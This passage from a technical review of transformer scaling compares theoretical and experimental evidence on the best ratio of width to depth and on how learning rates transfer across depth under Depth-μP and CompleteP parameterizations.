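They calculate this rank for transformers without softmax, ReLU or normalization. Each layer multiplies three copies of its input together (as query, key and value), so the degree of the output as a polynomial triples with every layer. As long as the depth L is below log₃ of the width N, the logarithm of the rank grows roughly as 3^L, and a shallower network would need to be enormously wider to match it. Above that threshold, the N coordinates of the residual vector limit the rank. Its logarithm then lies between about NL/2 and 2NL, so adding width increases it as much as adding depth does.

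This theorem covers finite networks and holds for almost all values of the weights. It involves no infinite limit, training or loss. It also doesn't give a best depth, because it treats width and depth alike above the threshold.

The recommendation comes from experiments with complete transformers of 6 to 48 layers and up to 600 million parameters. Among small networks, the deeper ones did worse than shallower ones of equal size, which the theory had not predicted. Above a certain size, the deeper ones did better. Levine and colleagues located this crossover for six pairs of neighboring depths and fitted

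ln N = 5.039 + 0.0555 L.

The straight line fits the six points very well, which supports a logarithmic relation between depth and width over that range. But its slope is far from the theoretical one. A threshold at L = log₃ N would require the width to triple for every additional layer, whereas the fitted line requires it to grow by 5.7%. For GPT-3's width of 12,288, the theoretical threshold is below 9 layers and the fitted one is near 80. The theory therefore predicts the logarithmic form of the curve, but both of its constants have to be estimated from experiments.

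At moderate sizes, this rule hardly differs from a constant ratio of 64. Outside that range they diverge:

| Parameters | Levine and colleagues | Constant N/L = 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million | L = 23, N = 555 | L = 14, N = 870 |
| 6.7 billion | L = 54, N = 3,150 | L = 51, N = 3,300 |
| 175 billion | L = 80, N = 13,500 | L = 153, N = 9,800 |
| 1 trillion | L = 95, N = 30,100 | L = 273, N = 17,500 |

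The 96-layer GPT-3 was too deep according to the logarithmic rule and too shallow according to the constant ratio. The choice may matter little for the loss. If Liu and Gore's formula still holds at a trillion parameters, the 95-layer network's loss is only about 0.011 higher than the 273-layer network's. The experiments also predate parameterizations such as CompleteP, so the deep networks may have done worse partly because their settings didn't suit their depth.

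### Tasks other than language

If the data affect the exponents or the coefficients, the best shape should differ between tasks. *Efficient Decoder Scaling Strategy for Neural Routing Solvers* (Luo, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes 12 transformers trained to find short round trips through 100 cities. The models combined depths of 6, 12, 24 and 42 with widths of 128, 256 and 512, and the paper reports how much longer their trips were than those of a strong conventional solver.

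They report that this excess length falls as a power of the number of parameters, P, with an exponent of 0.98 to 1.05 when one adds depth and 0.24 to 0.40 when one adds width. Because P is proportional to N²L, the exponents are the same in terms of depth, L, but twice as large in terms of width, N, at 0.48 to 0.80. Depth still has the higher exponent, but much of the apparent gap arises because doubling the width quadruples the number of parameters, while doubling the depth only doubles it.

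Inserting these numbers into N ∝ L^(b/a) would suggest that width should grow faster than depth, contrary to the paper's advice to build deep, narrow networks. The formula doesn't apply here, because Luo and colleagues fit a product of the form

excess length ∝ L^(−b) · N^(−a).

At a fixed N²L, this product equals a constant times L^(a/2−b), so it keeps falling as the network gets deeper whenever b is larger than a/2. When b is smaller, it keeps falling as the network gets shallower and wider, so no intermediate shape is best. If the loss is instead a sum of a width term and a depth term, the width term grows as the network gets deeper and narrower, and eventually further deepening no longer reduces the loss.

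They tested the advice with three networks of about 1.3 million parameters:

| Depth | Width | Excess length |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 128 | 0.464% |
| 24 | 64 | 0.297% |
| 96 | 32 | 0.184% |

Each fourfold increase in depth reduced the excess by somewhat more than a third. The fitted product predicts a reduction of more than half, so lack of width already hurts the narrow networks more than the formula implies. Surprisingly, the best network still had three times as many layers as coordinates. Each city is a point in the plane, so this task may not need the thousands of overlapping directions that a vocabulary does.

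In particle physics, by contrast, *How to scale your HEP ML models* (2026) finds that the best width-to-depth ratio N/L grows roughly as √P for networks of 10 to 100 million parameters. Widening a network without adding layers gives the same growth.

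## Whether the best learning rate stays put as transformers get deeper

The depth limits also predict that, under the right parameterization, the best learning rate for a shallow transformer will also be the best for a deep one. A team can check this without fitting exponents to losses.

### Reading a transfer plot

To test whether the best learning rate changes with depth, researchers train a shallow network many times with different learning rates and plot the final loss against the rate. The loss is lowest at an intermediate rate, because lower rates leave training unfinished and higher rates make it unstable. They then repeat this for deeper networks and check whether the loss is lowest at the same rate.

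The horizontal axis shows the base rate η₀, which can differ from the rate the optimizer uses. For example, if the tuned network has 2 layers, Depth-μP (α = 1/2) with Adam trains the matrices of a 128-layer network of the same width at η₀/√64 = η₀/8. If the valley moves to the right as layers are added, the rule lowers the rate too much, and if it moves to the left, the rule lowers it too little. Under CompleteP (α = 1), Adam's rate doesn't depend on depth, so the axis shows the actual rate.

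A shift in the best learning rate does harm only if the loss at the copied rate is noticeably higher than the minimum, so teams also plot the loss that each depth reaches with the small network's settings. Many sweeps double the rate between runs, so they miss shifts of less than about 40%. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) argues for numerical measures instead, such as whether larger models tolerate a badly set rate better than small ones. It also finds that transfer depends on warmup, a gradual rise in the learning rate at the start of training.

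Even when the best learning rate stays the same across depths, deeper networks may not perform better. When Yang and colleagues trained ReLU networks that apply the nonlinearity before the weight matrix, the best rate transferred well under Depth-μP, but going beyond 8 layers didn't lower the loss.

### Early results from image classifiers

The first evidence favored α = 1/2. In 2023, Bordelon, Noci and colleagues trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 for 20 epochs (passes through the data). Each block had one convolution, which plays the role of the weight matrix, and no normalization. With μP alone, the best learning rate transferred across width but not depth. When they also multiplied the branches by 1/√L, it transferred across both.

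Normalization layers fixed part of the problem in networks with unscaled branches, but the best learning rate transferred more consistently when the branches were scaled by 1/√L. In vision transformers, which treat patches of an image as tokens, the best rate transferred with or without this factor, so they are weak evidence about which α keeps it stable. The loss kept improving with depth when the factor was used, while the gains leveled off in normalized networks without it.

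Yang and colleagues tested a much wider range, from 8 to 1,024 layers, in image classifiers of width 256 with one matrix per block. They trained with Adam for 50 epochs. Under Depth-μP, the best base rate shifted slightly at first and settled near 0.001 from 64 layers on. When they scaled the branches but not the learning rate, the best rate shifted a lot. Without any depth scaling, it shifted even more, and very deep networks did worse even at their best rate. At α = 1, the best rate rose with depth, and the training loss was higher than under Depth-μP. For one-matrix blocks, these experiments support α = 1/2 over α = 1.

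### Where α = 1/2 ran into trouble

With two matrices per block, the best settings no longer transferred across depths. Yang and colleagues varied the learning rate together with a constant that multiplies every branch, and mapped the loss over both. In a network with 2 blocks, they could double the rate and divide the constant by four without changing the loss much. This is expected if the changes in the two matrices multiply each other, since doubling both quadruples their product. With 1,024 blocks, halving the constant offset a doubled rate, so the changes added up instead. The best combination of rate and constant also changed between 32 and 1,024 blocks.

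These maps show the quadratic term fading in trained networks, as the theory predicts for α = 1/2. Yang and colleagues concluded that no scaling by powers of L could make both the learning rate and the branch factor transfer across depths, because such scaling only shifts the map on logarithmic axes, whereas the map's shape had changed. Later researchers mostly studied an easier problem, in which they set the branch factor by a rule and searched only for the learning rate.

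The networks with two-matrix blocks also trained worse than one-matrix networks with the same number of parameters. Extending training from 11,000 to 38,000 steps helped ReLU networks without layer normalization catch up, but it didn't close the gap for normalized networks that used the absolute value as their activation function.

Yang and colleagues then trained transformers on about 4 billion tokens of web text. Halfway through training, the best learning rate was about the same at every depth. By the end, it fell with depth roughly as 1/√L, as Depth-μP prescribes. Deeper networks were worse early in training and better later. The constant in front of the branches hardly mattered. They thought the 1/√L rule might be useful for transformers but could fail if the architecture or the length of training changed slightly. They suggested measuring how the best rate changes with depth instead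 of relying on a formula.

### The CompleteP experiments

Dey and colleagues ran the first systematic comparison for language models. They used AdamW to train transformers with width 256 and between 2 and 128 layers, and they tuned the 2-layer network. Every network normalized the vector before each branch. Because the width never changed, μP was identical to the standard parameterization, so they compared no depth scaling, α = 1/2 and α = 1.

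In the first set of runs, every network trained on 300 million tokens over 1,144 steps, without weight decay. Only α = 1 kept the best learning rate stable from 2 to 128 layers. In a separate sweep, only α = 1 kept the best standard deviation for the initial weights stable. With the 2-layer network's settings used at every depth, only α = 1 gave a consistently lower loss as layers were added.

At α = 1/2, the best base learning rate rose with depth. Deeper networks reached lower losses than shallower ones only once the base rate was about 2^(−6), or 0.016, whereas the best rate under CompleteP was 2^(−8), or about 0.004. At 128 layers, the α = 1/2 rule divides the base rate by 8, so the matrices train at 0.002. If 0.016 is close to the best base rate at that depth, the best actual rate fell only by half between 2 and 128 layers, but the rule would cut it to an eighth.

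The loss curves show that at α = 1/2, deeper networks took longer to overtake shallower ones, much as in Yang and colleagues' transformers. A short training run can therefore make a deep network look worse than it would after more steps.

The first set of runs was short for the deeper networks. The 128-layer network has about 126 million parameters, including the token tables, so it was trained on only 2.4 tokens per parameter, compared with about 11 for the 2-layer network. In the second set, Dey and colleagues trained every network on 20 tokens per parameter, a common estimate of the ratio that makes the best use of compute. They also increased the batch size with compute and tuned the weight decay.

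All the methods then became much less sensitive to the learning rate, though CompleteP still reached the lowest losses with the rate copied from the 2-layer network. Reliable transfer therefore matters less in a long, well-tuned run than the first set of curves suggests. The sweeps also cover an unusual range of shapes. The 128-layer network has width 256, so its aspect ratio N/L is only 2, far below that of ordinary language models.

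### Transfer at α = 1 with newer optimizers

Several optimizers that compete with AdamW, including Muon, Shampoo and SOAP, compute the update for a whole weight matrix together, whereas Adam rescales each weight separately. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) derives depth rules for these optimizers by requiring every block to keep learning features, which leads to α = 1.

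Different optimizers can require different learning-rate rules at the same α. At α = 1, Muon's learning rate stays constant as depth grows, as Adam's does. One version of Shampoo overcompensates for the smaller gradients in deep networks, so its learning rate must fall as 1/L.

Qiu and colleagues tuned learning rates on networks with 3 layers and used the same rates in networks with up to 192 layers. For every optimizer they tried, α = 1 gave lower losses than unscaled branches and kept the early changes in the features more stable. Even with unscaled branches, the best learning rate changed less with depth than with width. They didn't compare α = 1 with α = 1/2, so their results support using some depth rule more than they support α = 1 in particular.

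Zheng and colleagues made that comparison by training GPT-2-style models on 300 million tokens, scaling from a base model with width 256 and 4 layers up to 256 layers. With two versions of Muon, the best base learning rate stayed nearly constant at α = 1 but shifted with depth at α = 1/2. Shampoo and Sophia, an optimizer that uses estimates of the loss's curvature, showed similar trends. When they added another matrix to every attention and feedforward branch, the best rate clearly increased with depth at α = 1/2 and did not change at α = 1. The best rate also stayed nearly constant at α = 1 when they increased width and depth together.

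In one of these tests, with one version of Muon, the best learning rate barely moved over the depths tested even with unscaled branches. Zheng and colleagues suspected that layer normalization was hiding a problem, so they removed it. Training with unscaled branches then became unstable and learning-rate transfer broke down, while networks with α = 1 remained stable even at 256 layers. Their results don't rule out other scaling rules, since small shifts in the best rate remained at α = 1, and with Sophia the standard parameterization reached a lower loss once they tuned the learning rate.

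Two later papers also support α = 1. *Learning Rate Transfer and Feature Learning Across Depth for Constrained Spectral Optimizers* (2026) tests Scion, an optimizer that controls how much each update can stretch a vector. Transfer and performance were both best at α = 1 in a small GPT, an image transformer and MLP-Mixer, an image classifier without attention. *On the Depth Transfer of Neural Optimizers via L-Smoothness* (2026) derives the factor 1/L from a worst-case bound on how sensitive the loss is to changes in all the layers. The paper acknowledges that the bound can't explain why α = 1/2 works for one-matrix blocks. Like the norm bound of Chickering and colleagues, it doesn't account for the cancellation between random branches.

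### Results that favor α = 1/2, or no rule at all

In other experiments, the learning rate transferred well in transformers with α = 1/2. Wang and colleagues trained their looped transformers on 10 billion tokens, with 12, 24 or 48 distinct layers and 1, 2, 4 or 8 loops. They tuned the base learning rate on the 12-layer network without loops and lowered the rate as 1/√L for the deeper ones. The tuned base rate, 0.00125, was the best of those tested for all twelve combinations.

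*Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) studies MuonH, a version of Muon that returns every weight matrix to its initial size after each step. MuonH also fixes the size of each update relative to the matrix, so the learning rate sets the percentage by which the matrix changes. For a branch factor c, the paper finds that the learning rate should be proportional to 1/(L·c), the same rule as for Adam.

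That rule allows both exponents, and the authors adopt Depth-μP. With it, the best base rate stayed between 0.014 and 0.016 as networks grew wider and deeper, from 8 to 24 layers. Without it, the best base rate fell from 0.016 to 0.008. They conclude that MuonH needs a depth rule, contrary to what its designers had claimed.

*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) reports measurements that support the designers. At a fixed width of 128 and 10 billion tokens per run, increasing depth 128-fold, from 4 to 512 layers, changed MuonH's best rate by a factor of at most about 1.4, compared with about 3 for AdamW and 4 for an ordinary version of Muon. The small change for MuonH is hard to reconcile with the other paper's result, in which the best rate halved when depth tripled. The discrepancy might come from the different ways the two papers grew the network, or from the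 hybrid arrangement of normalization layers used in this one.

*Optimal Scaling Needs Optimal Norm* (2025) also finds little need for a depth rule. Its best learning rate stayed near 1/4 under three ways of scaling the branches and three ways of scaling the initial weights. The sweep included only five rates, each double the previous one, so it would have missed moderate shifts.

Normalized transformers keep their vectors at a fixed length throughout the network. In *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026), lowering the hidden learning rate as Depth-μP prescribes made the best base rate increase sharply as the networks got deeper. The best base rate transferred better without this adjustment. The paper attributes the drift to the fact that training also adjusts how much each branch contributes, so the designer controls only the initial branch strengths and how fast they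 change. It says the result neither confirms nor refutes Dey and colleagues' case against α = 1/2.

### What could explain the conflict

Part of the disagreement comes from the range of depths tested. At α = 1/2, the quadratic term's relative size falls as 1/√L, so how much it shrinks depends on the ratio between the greatest and smallest depths.

| Study | Layers | Values of α compared | Factor by which the quadratic term's relative size falls at α = 1/2 |
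|---|---|---|---|
| Dey and colleagues | 2 to 128 | 0, 1/2, 1 | 8 |
| Qiu and colleagues | 3 to 192 | 0, 1 | 8 |
| Zheng and colleagues | 4 to 256 | 0, 1/2, 1 | up to 8 |
| Wang and colleagues | 12 to 48 | 1/2 | 2 |
| *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* | 8 to 24 | 0, 1/2 | 1.7 |

The two studies in which α = 1/2 worked increased depth only three- or fourfold, in tests that did not include α = 1. They show that Depth-μP can work over that range, which doesn't contradict a failure over a 64-fold range.

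A rough calculation shows that a test over a small range of depths could easily miss the problem. It assumes that the linear and quadratic terms have equally large effects in the small network, and that the best learning rate keeps their total effect constant. At α = 1/2, the best base rate then rises by about 20% when the depth triples or quadruples, and by about 70% when it grows 64-fold. The spread from 0.014 to 0.016 in the MuonH experiments is roughly comparable to the 20% shift. But Dey and colleagues found that the best rate shifted by about a factor of four, so either the nonlinear terms matter more than this estimate assumes or something else contributes.

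Normalization may also make α = 0 and α = 1/2 more alike. With unscaled branches (α = 0), the vector grows to about √L times the size of a single branch. If the network normalizes the vector before every branch and before the output, only relative sizes matter, and each branch makes up about 1/√L of the final vector, as it does at α = 1/2. The main difference at initialization is that the original token vector's share of the total shrinks as depth grows at α = 0 but not at α = 1/2. This would explain why Yang and colleagues found transformers insensitive to the branch constant, and why learning rates often seem to transfer well across depths in unscaled transformers with normalization but not in those without it.

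If so, the choice between Depth-μP and ordinary practice is mostly about whether to lower the learning rate as 1/√L. In several experiments, this rule lowers it too far. The AdamW networks in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* may be another case, if their branches were unscaled. Their best learning rate changed by a factor of only about 3 between 4 and 512 layers, whereas a 1/√L rule would have cut it by a factor of 11.

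Training length is another plausible cause. In Yang and colleagues' transformers, keeping the rate constant across depths was best halfway through training, but the 1/√L rule was right at the end. The two studies in which the best rate drifted under α = 1/2 trained GPT-style models on 300 million tokens, whereas the looped transformers trained on 10 billion and the MuonH networks on about 50 tokens per parameter. Longer training might favor lower rates in deeper networks. The AdamW result over a 128-fold range of depths doesn't fit this pattern well, because those runs were also long.

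In the MuonH study, the amount of training data also grew with network size. The paper separately found, using only 8-layer networks, that the best learning rate is proportional to the number of training tokens to the power −0.32. When width, depth and data all change at once, an error in one correction can offset an error in another, so a stable base rate is weaker evidence for the depth rule than it would be if only depth changed.

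Dey and colleagues have some evidence on both exponents from long training runs, which used 200 tokens per parameter and settings derived from the 2-layer network. The table gives the loss on unseen text for networks with about 300 million parameters in their layers.

| Depth and width | No depth scaling | α = 1/2 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L = 24, N = 1,024 | 2.451 | 2.455 | 2.443 |
| L = 125, N = 448 | 2.537 | 2.534 | 2.497 |

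α = 1 remained the best choice after long training, by about 0.01 at 24 layers and 0.04 at 125. These runs don't show where the best rate was for each method, and retuning might have closed the gap. For someone who wants to tune a very shallow transformer and copy its settings to a very deep one, though, they favor α = 1. For a three- or fourfold increase in depth, the experiments give no clear reason to prefer either exponent.

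## The best shape measured in trained transformers

To find the best shape experimentally, researchers train networks with different depths L and widths N at a fixed parameter count, meaning the same N²L, and look for the lowest loss. Repeating this at other sizes shows how the best shape changes as networks grow. The results conflict on whether larger transformers should become relatively wider or deeper.

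### One learning rate for every shape

The custom of keeping N/L near 100 comes from a sweep by Kaplan and colleagues. At about 1.5 billion parameters, a network with 6 layers and width 4,288 (N/L = 715) came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 layers and width 1,600 (N/L = 33). They concluded that shape matters very little, but this holds only if the parameter count excludes the tables that convert tokens to vectors. When they included those tables, performance seemed to depend strongly on the number of layers.

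A 3% difference in loss is small, but making it up would take about 1.8 times the compute, because loss in their scaling law falls as compute to the power −0.05. The measurement was also noisy. They report that repeated runs differ by about 0.05 in the loss, and 3% of the loss at this model size is only about 0.07.

For most runs they set the learning rate from the parameter count alone, which gives about 0.0003 at 1.5 billion parameters for every shape. Dey and colleagues object that this put deep networks at a disadvantage. The size of that disadvantage depends on which depth rule is right. Depth-μP sets the rate of the inner matrices in proportion to 1/(N√L), and since N²L is fixed at a given parameter count, it would also give every shape the same rate. But if the best rate falls more slowly with depth than 1/√L, as several of the transfer experiments found, a shared rate is too low for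 deep, narrow networks and too high for wide, shallow ones.

### The CompleteP sweep

Dey and colleagues repeated the experiment at about 50 million, 300 million and 1.5 billion parameters, not counting the token tables. They trained 25 shapes, with 2 to 179 layers, using μP without depth scaling, μP with α = 1/2 and μP with α = 1 (CompleteP). The hyperparameters again came from their 2-layer network. They trained each network on 20 tokens per parameter, whereas Kaplan and colleagues used the same number of tokens for every run.

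Among networks with equal N²L, wider ones need more compute because their larger token tables add parameters, and at 20 tokens per parameter they train on more text. Dey and colleagues therefore fitted a curve of loss against compute through the best network of each size and scored every shape by its distance from that curve.

| Parameters in the layers | Best shape under CompleteP | N/L |
|---|---|---|
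| 50 million | L = 16, N = 512 | 32 |
| 300 million | L = 24, N = 1,024 | 43 |
| 1.5 billion | L = 32, N = 1,984 | 62 |

The best shapes were the same under μP without depth scaling, and slightly wider at α = 1/2. So the missing depth rule did not move the optimum on this grid. It changed how quickly the loss rose on the deep side, as the losses at 1.5 billion parameters show:

| | L = 32, N = 1,984 | L = 179, N = 832 |
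|---|---|---|
| μP, no depth scaling | 2.302 | 2.386 |
| α = 1/2 | 2.326 | 2.417 |
| α = 1 | 2.286 | 2.330 |

CompleteP needed 11.8% less compute than μP to reach the same loss at the best shape, and 34.4% less at 179 layers. With α = 1/2, networks needed about 20% more compute than with μP at the best shape and 24% more at 179 layers. As in the longer runs, retuning each deep network might have narrowed the gaps.

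CompleteP also widened the range of acceptable shapes. At 1.5 billion parameters, width-to-depth ratios down to 11.8 stayed within 1% of the lowest loss, compared with 38.7 under μP. On a set of language tests, the 179-layer CompleteP network averaged 54.3%, the same as the 32-layer network trained with μP.

### What three points can support

Between the smallest and the largest size, the best width N rose 3.9-fold while the best depth L doubled, which as a power law is N ∝ L^1.95. The exponent is very close to 2, the value that minimizes a network's distance from its infinite limit. This doesn't confirm the square rule, because that rule isn't about the loss and the measurement is much too coarse to single out an exponent of 2.

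The main problem is that the sweep tested widely spaced depths. At 50 million parameters, the best network had 16 layers, and the nearest depths tested were 10 and 28. At 1.5 billion, the best had 32 layers, and the nearest depths tested were 18 and 53. Suppose the true best depth could lie anywhere up to the midpoint, on a logarithmic scale, between the winner and each neighbor. It would then be between 13 and 21 layers at the smallest size and between 24 and 41 at the largest, so it may have grown by as little as 1.1 times or as much as 3.3 times. A constant aspect ratio would require it to grow 3.1 times, which is just inside this range.

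The three points also fit a logarithmic law, since each doubling of the width adds eight layers, from 16 to 24 to 32. Levine and colleagues proposed a logarithmic relation, although their fit adds about 12.5 layers per doubling. Three points are too few to tell whether depth grows with the logarithm or the square root of width.

Part of the rise in N/L may come from the token tables. At 50 million parameters, going from 16 layers to the next wider shape raised the training compute by 13%, because the tables make up about half of the network. At 1.5 billion, the corresponding step raised it by less than 1%. A comparison at equal compute therefore penalizes width more in small networks than in large ones, which could make the best N/L rise with size even if the best ratio for the layers alone were constant.

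### Small models that prefer depth

Sun and colleagues find the opposite trend. They trained 152 shapes at twelve sizes from 0.3 to 50 million parameters, on web text that the networks read byte by byte. The best depth among the shapes they tried went from 6 layers at the smallest size to 20 at 10 million parameters and 40 at 50 million, with some reversals among the small sizes. To use all the runs and not just the winners, they fitted a parabola in the logarithm of depth, whose center could move with size. The fitted best depth is

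L ≈ 5.3 · (P/10⁶)^0.459.

Since P is proportional to N²L, the width then grows as P^0.27, so N ∝ L^0.59 and the aspect ratio falls as networks grow.

They also fitted the sum of a width term and a depth term, and obtained exponents of 0.49 for width and 0.27 for depth. By the rule N ∝ L^(b/a), these give N ∝ L^0.55, which is close to the first result, so the trend doesn't depend on the shape of the fitted curve. But both fits use the same runs, so any bias in them affects both results.

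The learning rate is a likely source of bias, since all sizes and shapes started from a base rate of 0.0003. If the best rate is roughly proportional to 1/N, this value may be too low for the narrow networks at small sizes and too high for the wide ones at large sizes. Wide shapes would then have an unfair advantage at small sizes and deep shapes at large sizes, which would exaggerate how much the best depth grows with size. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't tune for each depth or match compute, and don't offer the result as a rule for large models.

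Their losses also show how weak the preference is. These are the results on unseen text for some of the networks with 30 million parameters:

| Depth | Width | N/L | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 812 | 203 | 1.057 |
| 8 | 536 | 67 | 1.030 |
| 16 | 380 | 24 | 1.017 |
| 32 | 268 | 8.4 | 1.013 |
| 64 | 204 | 3.2 | 1.016 |

From 16 to 64 layers, the loss varies by less than 0.5%, while the aspect ratio varies by a factor of seven.

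Extrapolated to 1.5 billion parameters, a size where Dey and colleagues have data, the fitted formula gives about 150 layers and a width near 900. This is almost five times as deep as the best network in their sweep. The shape lies between two ratios they tested under CompleteP, which had losses about 1% and 2% above the minimum, so using it instead of their best shape would raise the loss by less than 2%.

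### Two studies that favor width

In *Gemstones*, McLeish, Kirchenbauer and colleagues released more than 4,000 checkpoints (copies of networks saved during training) from transformers of many shapes with up to 2 billion parameters. They included runs with different learning rates and with a cooldown, a final phase in which the learning rate falls. Their main finding is that the recommended shapes and sizes depend heavily on how the experiments are designed and which checkpoints are used in the fit.

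Dey and colleagues attribute the study's preference for shallower networks to its training settings. The study divided the learning rate by √L, as in Depth-μP, but left out the other adjustments that α = 1/2 requires. This made training unstable for deep networks, so they performed worse than they could have.

Fahim and Karim make the much stronger claim that designers have been making language models far too deep, based on training 30 networks with 17 million to 7 billion parameters. In their account, the gradient shrinks as it passes back through the layers, and adding layers past a critical depth raises the loss. They state that the best depth L grows as C^0.12 and the best width N as C^0.34, where C is compute, so N ∝ L^2.8.

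Their derivation can't produce these exponents. It starts from a loss of the form

A/P^a + B/T^b + (a penalty for excess depth),

where T is the number of training tokens and C = 6PT. It then assumes that the depth is below the critical value, which makes the penalty zero. What remains depends on shape only through P ≈ 12N²L. Setting its derivative with respect to L to zero gives one equation. The derivative with respect to N is the same expression multiplied by 2L/N, so it gives the same equation again. The result fixes the product N²L and says nothing about how to divide it. A network with 24 layers of width 1,792 and one with 6 layers of width 3,584 have equal N²L, and the formula assigns them equal losses.

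Fahim and Karim get a definite answer by dividing the two equations and treating the quotient as a relation between exponents, which is invalid. Their final formula also doesn't yield the numbers they report. With their values, a = 0.076 and b = 0.095, it gives 0.28 for both exponents, which would mean a constant aspect ratio.

The penalty only sets an upper limit on depth, so it doesn't fix the argument. Under the formula, every shape below that limit is equally good, but their measurements show that networks can also be too shallow. At a little over a billion parameters, a 24-layer network had a lower loss than a 12-layer one (2.821 versus 2.847), even though the 12-layer network was 9% larger.

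Contrary to their headline, the best depth they measured grew faster than the best width from 1 billion to 3 billion parameters. The best of five shapes at 1 billion had 24 layers and width 1,792, and the best of five at 3 billion had 40 layers and width 2,432. Depth grew by a factor of 1.67 and width by 1.36, so N/L fell from 75 to 61. At 7 billion they trained only two shapes, with 32 and 64 layers. The shallower one did better by 0.12, but two shapes are too few to locate an optimum, and the deeper network had 7% fewer parameters.

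Fahim and Karim also recommend that depth never exceed about 2.5 times the natural logarithm of the width. That allows 19 layers at a width of 2,432, but their best network of that width has more than twice as many. The clearest small-scale evidence for a critical depth is that, at width 512, a 24-layer network had a loss of 3.468, compared with 3.435 for 16 layers. However, a 32-layer network did better than the 24-layer one, at 3.441, and the differences are smaller than the variation between runs that Kaplan and colleagues measured. Fahim and Karim used the same random seed throughout to remove such noise, but networks of different shapes have different starting weights even with the same seed.

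The results still show that very deep networks did badly with a learning rate of 0.0003 for every shape and no depth scaling. At about 1.1 billion parameters, the network with 80 layers and width 1,024, an aspect ratio of 12.8, had a loss 5.6% above the best. In the CompleteP sweep at a similar size, a network with a ratio of about 12 had a loss only 1% above the best. The training data and run lengths also differed, but much of the deep network's extra loss probably came from the tuning.

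### Predictions and measurements side by side

Each relation in the next table gives the shape that minimizes either the distance to a limit or the loss. For comparison, the last column shows how depth grows with the number of parameters under each relation.

| Source | Basis | Width and depth | Depth grows as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roberts and Yaida | Theory of signals in untrained networks | N ∝ L | P^0.33 |
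| *ResNets of All Shapes and Sizes* | Theory of the distance to the limit, M ∝ N | N ∝ L² | P^0.20 |
| Zhou and Bordelon | Theory of the distance to a limit with fixed N/(ML) | N ∝ L², M ∝ L | P^0.25 |
| *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* | Theory of the loss, for data with variances k^(−r) | N ∝ L^(1/r) | P^(r/(r+2)) |
| Levine and colleagues | Theory of expressive power, constants fitted to experiments | L linear in log N | log P |
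| Liu and Gore | Assumed exponents, coefficients fitted to the Chinchilla models | N ≈ 64L | P^0.33 |
| Liu and colleagues | Exponents fitted to the Chinchilla models | N ∝ L^1.2 | P^0.29 |
| Kaplan and colleagues | Sweep, up to 1.5 billion parameters | No clear preference | — |
| Dey and colleagues | Sweep, 50 million to 1.5 billion | N ∝ L^1.95 | P^0.20 |
| Sun and colleagues | Sweep, 0.3 to 50 million | N ∝ L^0.59 | P^0.46 |
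| Fahim and Karim, stated exponents | Invalid derivation | N ∝ L^2.8 | P^0.15 |
| Fahim and Karim, best shapes | Two sizes, 1 and 3 billion | N ∝ L^0.6 | P^0.46 |

The measured exponents span nearly the whole range of predicted ones, so almost any theory agrees with at least one sweep. None of the sweeps is precise enough to confidently reject a constant ratio of depth to width.

The shapes of existing models aren't conclusive either. Liu and Gore find that several model families cluster near their predicted ratio, but call this unsurprising because the designers had probably tried different ratios themselves.

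The CompleteP sweep provides a separate test of Liu and Gore's formula, in which the part of the loss that depends on shape is 381/N + 2.98/L. The formula's best width-to-depth ratio is 64, which agrees well with the measured 62 at 1.5 billion parameters but not with the 32 measured at 50 million. It is inaccurate away from the optimum. It predicts that going from 32 layers of width 1,984 to 179 layers of width 832 raises the loss by 0.19, but the measured increase was 0.044 under CompleteP and 0.084 without any depth scaling. The data and tokenizer differed from Chinchilla's, but this seems unlikely to explain such a large gap. More likely, the Chinchilla models are too similar in shape to show how a very narrow network performs.

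### Why the sweeps disagree

The studies by Sun and colleagues and by Dey and colleagues overlap at 50 million parameters, where one found that 40 layers of width 332 worked best and the other found that 16 layers of width 512 did. Scale alone therefore can't explain their disagreement, even if the best depth grows quickly in small networks and slowly in large ones.

The two studies would probably conflict more if they had compared networks on the same basis. A byte-level network has a vocabulary of only 256, so its token tables are tiny and extra width adds fewer parameters. Sun and colleagues also compared networks at equal parameter counts, whereas Dey and colleagues corrected for compute, which penalizes width in small networks. Both differences should have favored wider networks in the byte-level study. But reading bytes may itself favor narrower, deeper networks. They may need less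 width, if width serves mainly to fit many token directions into one vector, and more layers to assemble letters into words.

Tuning matters most for deep shapes, and not only in language models. *Scaling Laws for Emulation of Stellar Spectra* (2025) describes a sweep of 362 transformers that predict the spectra of stars. Parameter count predicted the loss well, and the ratio of depth to width mattered less, except that networks with fewer than four layers did much worse. Adding layers at first helped as much as adding width, but it made training unstable sooner. The paper suggests that extreme depths may need some retuning.

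Because the optimum is flat, a small error in the loss becomes a large error in the estimated best shape, which makes all the other problems worse. At 1.5 billion parameters under CompleteP, the loss rises by 1% when the ratio falls from 62 to 11.8. If the curve is a parabola in the logarithm of the ratio, an error of 0.1% in the loss could hide a change in the ratio by a factor of 1.7 in either direction. The measured ratio only doubled between the smallest and the largest networks, so errors of that size at both ends could account for the whole trend.

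Real errors are often larger. *Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints* (2026) estimates that changing the random seed alters the loss by about 0.8% in its comparison of width-to-depth ratios. A mixture-of-experts model has many feedforward blocks in each layer and uses only a few of them for each token. The runs used only 4 billion tokens, and longer ones may vary less. With errors of 0.8%, the same parabola would leave the best ratio uncertain by a factor of more than four in either direction.

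Even though the loss curve is flat, a suboptimal shape can add noticeably to the cost of a large training run. In the CompleteP sweep, the reported savings imply that a network with a loss 1% above the best needs about 20% more compute to match it.

The curve also has a steep side, where models are wide and shallow. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compares a 36-layer model with a wider 9-layer one, both with 1.01 billion parameters outside the token tables. The deeper model was better throughout. By the standard parameter count, their width-to-depth ratios would be about 42 and 340, so the result agrees with the CompleteP sweep, but it doesn't show where adding layers stops helping. The report also notes that deeper models need more memory to train, which a loss curve doesn't show. Activation memory grows with NL, so quadrupling the layers at the same parameter count roughly doubles it.

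### Layers of unequal width

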